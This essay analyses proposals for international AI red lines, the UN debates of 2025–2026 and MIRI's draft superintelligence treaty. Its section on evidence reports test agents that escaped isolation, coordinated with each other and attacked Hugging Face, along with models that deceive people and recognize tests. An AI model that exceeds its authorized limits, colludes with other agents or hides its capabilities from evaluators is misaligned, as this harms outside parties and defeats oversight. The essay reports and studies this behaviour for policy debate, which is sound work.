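The next premise is that companies and states would suffer only part of the harm they risk causing. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable. Governments have a similar problem. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a pandemic killed the same share of people in every country, a government that counted only American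 lives would ignore 96% of the deaths.

But companies don't capture all the benefits of their products either. If the same model were worth an extra $20 billion to patients and customers, a rule against releasing it would do more harm than good on these numbers. The argument from uncompensated risk supports narrow prohibitions much better than broad ones, because few legitimate users lose anything when a model refuses to help design a virus, but many could lose from a general limit on capability.

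Campaigners argue that companies will drop voluntary pledges under competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling severe risks, and removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

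This is close to what the argument implies would happen. A company that pauses alone bears all the disadvantages of pausing, and the world gains little if a less careful rival carries on. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that such a pause might even make everyone less safe. But this defence also supports the campaigners' case, because a rule that bound the rival too would have removed the reason for dropping the promise.

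Other voluntary limits held in the same year. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance from a $200 million contract with the Department of War, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its model training after a serious security incident, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Keeping these limits risked a contract or a few weeks of work, while an open-ended pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier. Three cases from two companies are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that companies are least likely to keep voluntary limits when doing so would hurt them most.

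Campaigners conclude that the world needs common, enforceable limits. This assumes that national laws are not enough. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponize AI is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the same is true of frontier AI in general, matching laws in the United States and China would cover most of it without a treaty.

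Each government would still fear that the other might not pass or enforce its law. As in the assurance game, a treaty could ease that fear by giving each side some way to check on the other. So the argument supports an agreement on a few severe dangers among the states that have frontier developers, but gives less support to a long list of prohibitions for all 193 UN members.

### Are the risks speculative?

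People who prefer to wait for evidence often call these dangers speculative. The International AI Safety Report is the main scientific assessment that governments have commissioned. According to the campaign's website, the report's 2026 edition recognizes red lines as an emerging idea in governance, which is weaker than recommending them.

A separate UN scientific panel reported in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told delegates in July that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognize when they are being tested.

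Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report and signed both appeals, so these sources are less independent than they look. But the UN panel has 40 members, and other researchers can repeat the tests he described. The reports support the claim that severe harm is possible, but a government deciding whether to accept a burdensome treaty also needs some idea of how likely that harm is.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 provided more direct evidence. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills went beyond the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had sent messages to each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic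 disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organizations during tests with faulty settings, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorized constraints that its operator can no longer prevent or limit the outcome. The OpenAI agents met the first part of this definition, since nobody had authorized them to attack an outside company. They met the second part only until OpenAI noticed their conduct and could act to restrain them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents on 20 July, when it found that they were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

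Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Going by the plain meaning of these terms, the July incident was at least a deviation and perhaps a brief, bounded loss of control. It was not strict loss of control, which is the kind that matters for extinction risk.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. To threaten humanity, a system would have to survive a determined effort to shut it down, obtain resources on a large scale and do worldwide damage, whether on purpose or as a side effect. None of the agents did this. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. Developers had also given these systems cyber tasks, and human error caused the faulty settings in Anthropic's tests.

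Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to the view that advanced AI will eventually escape human control for good. Suppose also that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if that view is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong, because careless testing alone could produce them. The person's probability should then rise to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.57), or about 7%. The incidents are much stronger evidence against the narrower belief that agents under test will stay within the limits their developers intended.

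### Turning a red line into a rule

Even if the dangers are real, the proposed lines may be too vague to enforce. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that nobody can mechanically decide whether an act causes "harm" or evades "human control", so regulators must break such terms into smaller rules that they can verify. This is easier for a ban on AI systems copying themselves, which is an identifiable event, than for a ban on "power-seeking", which might cover a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power.

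The self-replication line is therefore a fair test. It has a respectable source, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. The campaign's version covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization", and an inspector would struggle to apply nearly every part of that definition.

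The phrase "capable of" would require a test, and a model that recognizes tests might hide what it can do. A rule about an event, such as the making of a copy, is easier to write. "Significantly improving" has to be removed. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a London meeting in December 2025 pointed out that developers already use AI to improve AI and that progress is continuous, so any limit would be arbitrary.

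"Replicating" also needs a definition, which could be starting a new running copy of a model or moving its weights to another machine. Commercial services start new copies automatically when demand rises, too fast for a person to approve each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that people set the policy in advance, that the operator register each copy when it is created, and that the law prohibit unregistered copies. A workable rule might then read as follows.

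> A company that runs a model trained with more than 10^25 operations must enter every running copy in a register, with the time, the machine and the person whose standing authorization covers it. Any copy missing from the register is a violation.

An inspector could arrive at a data centre without notice, count the running copies and compare the total with the register. If the register lists 40,000 copies and the inspector counts 40,012, the company has to explain the extra 12. An inspector with time to check only 3,000 of the 40,000 would still have about a 96% chance of finding at least one unregistered copy if there were 40, but only a 7.5% chance if there were one.

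The new rule drops much of the original red line. The original covered systems that could copy themselves, but the new rule applies only after a system has done so. It also no longer covers self-improvement or smaller models. A company could comply by authorizing a million copies for any purpose, which would make human authorization a formality. Models with published weights need an exemption, because otherwise every download would be a violation. Inspectors visit the company's own machines, so they would miss the copy that people fear most, which would be running elsewhere.

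The rule would not have caught the July incident either. OpenAI had apparently started those agents itself, so they could all have been in the register while they attacked another company. The remaining record-keeping duty is still useful because it would expose careless operators and help investigators after an accident. Preventing accidents requires other rules, such as those on security and testing, and each will be weakened in the same way.

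Narrower prohibitions are already entering law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that prohibitions in these jurisdictions mostly cover particular uses of AI. About half are in binding law, and about half specify a way to detect violations. The international debate is mostly about dangerous capabilities, where red lines most need an international agreement and are hardest to write down.

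Supporters can reply that a treaty need not contain the technical definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits toxic chemicals intended as weapons in general terms, and separately lists the substances inspectors should watch. An AI treaty could also state its prohibition broadly and leave a technical body to write the equivalent of the register rule. That answers the complaint about vagueness reasonably well, but only if governments trust the technical body, which would make most of the real decisions.

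### Rules that age and rules that nobody can enforce

Prohibitions on AI can become outdated within a few years. Participants at the London meeting worried that more efficient training will make limits based on compute ineffective, such as the 10^25 threshold in the register rule. A ban on self-improvement faces a worse problem, because companies had begun using AI to improve AI before governments could agree on a limit.

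Red lines about uses last much longer than those about capabilities. A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons will mean the same thing in twenty years, whatever models can do by then. The technical body would have to update its definitions of capabilities regularly.

Enforcing the red lines is harder. The organizers suggest a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would need methods suited to software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) begins by restating governance goals as rules about models, data and code.

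A bigger problem is that developers may be unable to show that they comply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that for many current language models, "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are opaque, they learn by imitating human text, and determined users keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. The commentary argues that developers must then redesign the models, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that the risk of failure is extremely low before starting the plant.

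Taken literally, this would remove most of today's chatbots from the market, because no developer can prove that its model will never help anyone with a weapon. Few governments would accept that. Governments would probably settle for a standard like the AI Act's, which requires developers to use state-of-the-art tests and reduce the risks they find. Such a standard is worth having, but it would still allow some of the risk that the signatories wanted to prohibit.

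Companies might also avoid some rules by keeping their best models internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The campaign's example red line on weapons of mass destruction prohibits only deployment, so it might not cover a model that never leaves the company, depending on how lawyers define "deployment".

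### Whether the important states would join

The long negotiations over autonomous weapons, one of six areas where the campaign says all its workshops found unacceptable risks, show the participation problem most clearly. In September 2025 Guterres asked governments to conclude a binding ban by 2026 (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to keep talking until 2028. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists blamed Russia, the United States and other military powers for blocking stronger language (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

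The organizers answer that Cold War rivals agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones, and that coalitions without the largest military powers banned landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. These treaties have had mixed results. The biological weapons ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. The landmine ban achieved more without the great powers, partly because mines harm people where they are laid, so each country that joins makes its own territory safer. An AI agreement would not protect its members in the same way, because a dangerous model can cause harm anywhere.

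The Chemical Weapons Convention is the organizers' best precedent, since it has inspectors and has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But the United States and Russia both joined it. The campaign's website lists Vance among the leaders who have expressed support for binding international guardrails on AI, which is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech or with American policy since then.

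A smaller coalition could still reach companies whose governments do not join. The EU already does this by setting conditions for access to its market. According to dpa-AFX, Macron argued in November 2026 that companies should have to accept the principles of a new Paris Call for AI Security before selling in a market. Such conditions would work for commercial products, but not for military systems or models that a company uses only in its home country.

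Narrow red lines also have a better chance of agreement than a full list. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though in a political statement, not a treaty. Agreement among all UN members is much harder to reach. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called it "almost impossible".

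Governments had made little progress as the campaign's end-of-2026 deadline approached. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to finish it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

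## The United States at the United Nations, 2025–2026

Guterres had already proposed a framework of this kind to the General Assembly in September 2026. By then the UN had two bodies for civilian AI, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on governance, which the United States had let the General Assembly create without a vote in August 2025. Less than six months after that, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and in September 2026 Trump told the Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Neither body can make a binding rule, so the United States is probably worried about what they might lead to.

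### Two bodies that cannot make rules

The UN committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, while Biden was president. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025, with no country asking for a vote.

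The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI text but didn't. It was willing to stand alone at the same meeting, where its representative demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions no American remark on the AI text, but it is not an official record, so American diplomats may have registered a reservation elsewhere.

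The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the panel 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Each year they synthesize existing research in a summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel has no right to test a model or demand information from a company, so it depends on what developers and other researchers choose to publish.

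The dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and other groups discuss subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source models and poorer countries' access to computing. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write their own summary, which no government has to accept.

The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. Both are limited to non-military AI.

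Other parts of the UN have more power, but not enough to bind the United States against its will. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a subject like AI. The Security Council can issue orders that every member must obey, but the United States, as one of five permanent members, can veto them.

Reports without legal force can still lead to law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which also avoids prescribing policy, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. American officials who dislike that outcome have some reason to be wary of a similar panel for AI. But the climate treaty bound the United States only because the Senate consented to it. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's experts don't need government approval for their findings. This makes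 the AI panel more independent, but its findings easier for a government to disown.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

On 24 September 2025 South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened a debate on AI and international security. Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bengio warned that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He asked governments to plan for this even if it was unlikely, and to develop ways of verifying agreements because countries may not trust one another. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), covers most of the speeches.

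Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control" of AI. He said a flourishing future depended on the freedom of citizens, the cooperation of statesmen and the sovereignty of nations, not on "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also called "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" dangers to progress.

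Kratsios did not answer Bengio's evidence. He called the concern ideological, but that is a claim about why people hold it, and people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. He listed a scientific claim about loss of control alongside two political causes that the administration opposed, although a person can reject both causes and still worry about loss of control. He did accept that misused AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen "systems of political control".

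Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the UN, in less than five minutes, that it would not dictate American policy. Axios (2025) warned that this approach might leave the United States with no part in a global agreement on handling AI disasters. That would also hurt the other parties, because the agreement would leave out most of the leading developers.

### China, Russia and the African members

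Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, wanted the UN to play "a central role" in AI governance and called the Security Council's part indispensable. He welcomed the panel and the dialogue, and said that AI must stay under human control. He also attacked "high fences around a small yard", an allusion to American controls on chip exports, and promised developing countries 200 training programmes. China did not offer to limit the training of frontier models, nor had it done so in its governance plan of July 2025.

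Russia supported the UN but objected to the Security Council as the forum. Its representative doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate to maintain peace and security. He added that the Council has only 15 members and gives too many seats to Western states, which could use it to lock in their technological lead. Russia preferred specialized bodies open to every state, such as the UN's new mechanism on cyber security and the expert group on autonomous weapons. It welcomed the panel and the dialogue, provided that both respect state sovereignty.

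The Russian representative also criticized the Bletchley and Paris summits as exclusive gatherings, a description that fits Bletchley better than the much larger Paris summit. He asked who would decide which uses of AI are "responsible". His question resembles Vance's complaint about misinformation rules, although Russia feared Western governments rather than censors. Unlike Kratsios, the Russian representative said that racing to outpace rivals without enough attention to safety could pose an existential risk to humanity.

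Russia's argument about membership has some merit, but it also suits a country with a veto and few frontier AI developers. Specialized bodies often work by consensus, which lets one state delay an agreement, and activists blamed Russia and other powers for the slow progress on autonomous weapons.

The three African members of the Council wanted more international rules and a larger share of the technology. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia asked for global standards and warned of "digital colonialism". Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He also said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, particularly military ones.

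Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, made the most direct case for global governance. He argued that because a few countries and companies develop and regulate most AI, the world needs a framework to limit the harm that such concentrated power can do to everyone else. He introduced the subject by recalling how Africans had already suffered from other countries' technology, when European ships carried them into slavery and gunpowder devastated the continent.

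Guterres launched the dialogue at an informal meeting the next day. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, delegates focused on AI's social, economic and scientific effects. At the meeting, Spanish Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called the UN the "legitimate and inclusive forum" for building consensus on AI.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly still had to appoint the panel. Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office. The list included two Americans, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, and two Chinese experts.

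This time the United States demanded a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 members did not vote, so about 61% of the whole membership voted in favour. Newsday (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the United States made the same criticism of the dialogue and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Lovelace also said the UN had chosen the panel in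 a "non-transparent way" and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies to promote surveillance.

The panel may only summarize research, so the charge of regulation doesn't apply to it. No country may have more than two of its 40 members, which also weakens the worry about authoritarian influence. But an expert serving in a personal capacity can still depend on a government at home. Ukraine abstained for this reason, objecting that the Russian member had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

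The complaint about the selection has more merit, because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole and a government with doubts about one expert could not reject that person alone. The UN did have to publish its criteria and invite applications, which is more open than many international appointments. Britain voted for the panel but asked its members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. If the American government wanted a more transparent panel, it could have made similar requests as well as opposing the appointments.

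### Geneva and the second Council debate

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 member states were invited to discuss AI, and the panel's first report was available to them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists the meeting among several events held within six weeks, including a G7 summit with AI executives. Guterres called for a global system of governance and warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to programmers who accept a model's code without checking it. The 2025 resolution allowed the meeting to produce a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, but no rules.

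On 22 September, Guterres told the General Assembly that countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. Later that day, Trump said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and asked the world to call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it "sound fake", as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

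The next day France convened the Security Council to hear from the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems in July. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole.

Their requests were more modest than these warnings. Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted an agreement against using AI to build biological weapons, better verification methods, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

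Binding international rules on AI would not require a world regulator. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed on a treaty that requires them to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect those countries. The United States joined it without giving anyone else control of American reactors. A similar duty to report AI incidents would be binding but would still leave each government to regulate its own companies.

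Some scepticism about the executives is fair. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Common standards could also be easier for them to meet than for a new competitor. But Altman and Amodei also argued against their own authority, and Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

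According to A News, Kratsios replied that the dangers were no reason to pause development or create new global structures, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he supported exchanges of best practice between governments that build their own expertise. That position would be compatible with Altman's reporting channels if they were voluntary.

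China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he also criticized countries that form a technological "clique" and make others take sides, and he promoted open-source models. Promoting open-source models conflicts with emergency response, because a developer can't withdraw every copy of a dangerous model after publishing it. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitation could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe".

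### Laws from accountable legislatures

Kratsios made the sovereignty argument most clearly in that second debate, when he said, "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He told the other governments to do the same for their own people.

The argument rests partly on accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who supports a bad AI law, but they can't remove the staff of an international agency, even if its rules keep a useful medical product from patients.

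The Senate would vote on any treaty, which weakens this objection. The objection is much stronger when a treaty lets an international body change the rules later, as an AI treaty would probably need to do because technical limits go out of date. For example, the Senate might approve a limit of 10^26 operations, and a committee might lower it to 10^24 five years later without the Senate's consent.

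A treaty can let each party reject an amendment within a fixed period. The International Health Regulations work this way, and in July 2025 the Trump administration rejected changes that the World Health Organization's members had adopted. The drawback for an AI safety treaty is that the country most likely to opt out of a tighter limit is the one whose developers it would restrict.

Kratsios also argued that central control invites tyranny. A body able to stop any AI project in the world would need to monitor every developer and be able to force them to stop. Whoever captured it could use those powers to disable rivals or watch opponents, and no country would be outside its reach. A defender of Kratsios could add that separate national laws make mistakes easier to detect, because neighbouring countries can see when one country's rule fails and choose differently.

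This danger depends on how much power the body has. A would-be tyrant would have reason to capture an agency that can shut down data centres, but would gain very little from an office that collects accident reports. The argument therefore supports limiting and dividing an international body's powers, but it is a poor reason to oppose the panel or the dialogue.

Kratsios's own programme also involves some centralization. He wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard", with allies building their national systems on American technology. A country can refuse to buy that technology, which it can't do with a binding law, but refusing becomes expensive once its hospitals and tax offices depend on American models.

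His appeal to elected representatives would also have been more persuasive if he could have cited a law. The American measures he listed were tests with developers, clearinghouses for sharing information about software flaws, and guidance on existing law enforcement powers, none of which required Congress to pass a new statute.

### What UN officials and poorer countries reply

UN officials answer that they are not trying to regulate AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the secretary-general's technology envoy, said that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN's mechanisms will provide "platforms for international cooperation", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

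Gill was right about the panel and the dialogue. But Guterres had asked the Security Council for regulatory frameworks that same week, and according to CSIS, the UN report that first proposed a regular policy dialogue called for it to work towards "a multilateral AI governance framework". Some supporters hope that discussion will lead to rules, so Kratsios had reason to fear "drift", though the United States could refuse to join at any stage.

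A treaty would still affect American companies if the United States refused to join it. If most large markets adopted the same rules, a developer in California would have to follow them to sell there, as it already does with the EU's AI Act. If the American government stayed out of the discussions, it would have less influence on those rules.

Other critics argue that sovereignty cannot protect anyone from the worst dangers. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would help Americans survive a pandemic caused by a biological weapon made abroad with AI. Kratsios could answer that he favours cooperation among statesmen, so the disagreement is about whether voluntary cooperation is enough when a country gains by neglecting it.

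Kabba goes further in the argument about concentrated power, using the principle of accountability against the American position. If people should have a say over those who make decisions for them, Sierra Leoneans should have some say over frontier AI. They can't vote in American elections, and their own parliament has no authority over a training run in Virginia.

Sierra Leone's parliament could regulate the AI products sold there, as Kratsios recommended. But such a law can influence developers only if the market is too valuable for them to leave. The EU's market is that valuable, but Sierra Leone has fewer than 10 million people, most of them poor, and a developer that disliked its rules could withdraw at almost no cost. Even a perfect domestic law would not protect the country from a cyber attack or an epidemic that began elsewhere.

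A vote at the UN is an imperfect remedy. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many member governments did not win a free election. The representation argument supports giving affected countries a voice, access to safety information and perhaps compensation for harm. It is a weaker argument for letting a majority of governments write rules for American developers, particularly if those governments would bear few of the costs.

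The African members asked for data centres, training and a part in setting standards, and much of what they wanted would not restrict frontier AI. The American export programme offers some of this to buyers, but buying a system gives a country no influence over how its developer tests future systems.

### The biological weapons offer

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralized control of AI, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty, and would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

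The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to create an inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Trump's offer was therefore a notable change of tone from earlier American governments, which had long been sceptical in this area.

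Trump's offer is consistent with what Kratsios said if the administration objected only to international control over AI, because governments would be using AI to enforce a rule about something else. The United States also supported a 2004 Security Council resolution that ordered every state to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The American position is therefore hard to read as a general objection to binding rules or to the UN.

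Trump gave no technical details, but such a system would probably search trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and orders for equipment or DNA. Illegal laboratories would be hard to identify, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. If 10 of 10,000 relevant laboratories were illegal, and the system flagged 90% of those and only 5% of the rest, it would flag 9 illegal laboratories and about 500 legal ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

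Inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites to find out which alarms were real. AI could make inspections more efficient by narrowing 10,000 possible sites to about 500, but it couldn't replace inspections. The proposal would therefore still require the inspections that the United States rejected in 2001, unless governments agreed to act on suspicion alone.

The other parties would also have to trust the model. If an American company trained it and kept its workings secret, China could reasonably suspect that it was designed to overlook American laboratories or to collect intelligence on Chinese ones. A system "everyone can trust" would need international rules, although only for an AI system with a narrow purpose. The parties would have to agree on its training data, share tests of its accuracy and each have some way to check that nobody had altered it.

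American diplomats continued to cooperate on some related subjects. In the autumn of 2025 they joined the consensus on a UN resolution on information technology security, but asked that the new mechanism on the subject not add exorbitant costs, according to the United States' *Explanation of vote*. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said he opposed global frameworks for AI but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on certain security threats.

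Amodei's proposed agreement against AI-assisted biological weapons would serve the same purpose as Trump's verification system, and the Action Plan already called for testing models for biological risks. But to have much effect, the agreement would have to place duties on the companies that develop the models, and in September 2026 the United States was still unwilling to accept such duties under an international agreement.

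## A draft treaty on advanced AI and the problem of verification

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a treaty to stop companies and governments from developing superintelligence, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The researchers took much of the treaty's design from arms control and meant the halt to last for decades if necessary. They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI, which the Trump administration was trying to extend.

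The draft treaty includes specific numbers, so readers can work out what inspectors would have to find and how easily a violator might avoid detection. Most public calls for binding rules are much less specific.

### Limits, registers and penalties

The MIRI draft bars countries from allowing AI training runs above 10^24 operations, or more than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect. Runs above 10^22 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who also check that the code uses only approved techniques. Smaller runs need no permission.

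This ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of Biden's reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones at the frontier. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They point out that in 1922 the naval powers also accepted limits below the size of their existing fleets, and scrapped dozens of warships.

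Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Each country has 120 days to move its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own schedule, since an appendix allows two years to find all clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

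Inspectors would monitor declared facilities continuously. If a member suspects a secret site, it can request a "challenge inspection", and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the order. But the order has to come from an Executive Council that acts by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

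*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* removes this veto and gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. This version of the treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Its voting rule is better for catching cheats, but the two countries whose membership matters most would find it harder to accept.

A country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. The Council can then require closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Members may also take such action on their own evidence, subject to later review by the Council, against countries inside or outside the treaty. A finding of violation needs consensus too, so the formal penalties would fall mainly on countries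 other than the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues base the use of force partly on the UN Charter's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far this lets a state strike first. Members would also promise not to treat a measured strike as aggression. It is hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise after an attack on its territory.

Any country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large computing clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

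The draft's deadlines run from the day it enters into force, but no clause determines when that happens. If two ratifications were enough to bring it into force, developers could move to countries that had not joined. If every country with advanced AI had to ratify it first, any one of them could block it. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has been similarly blocked. It needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, have not ratified it.

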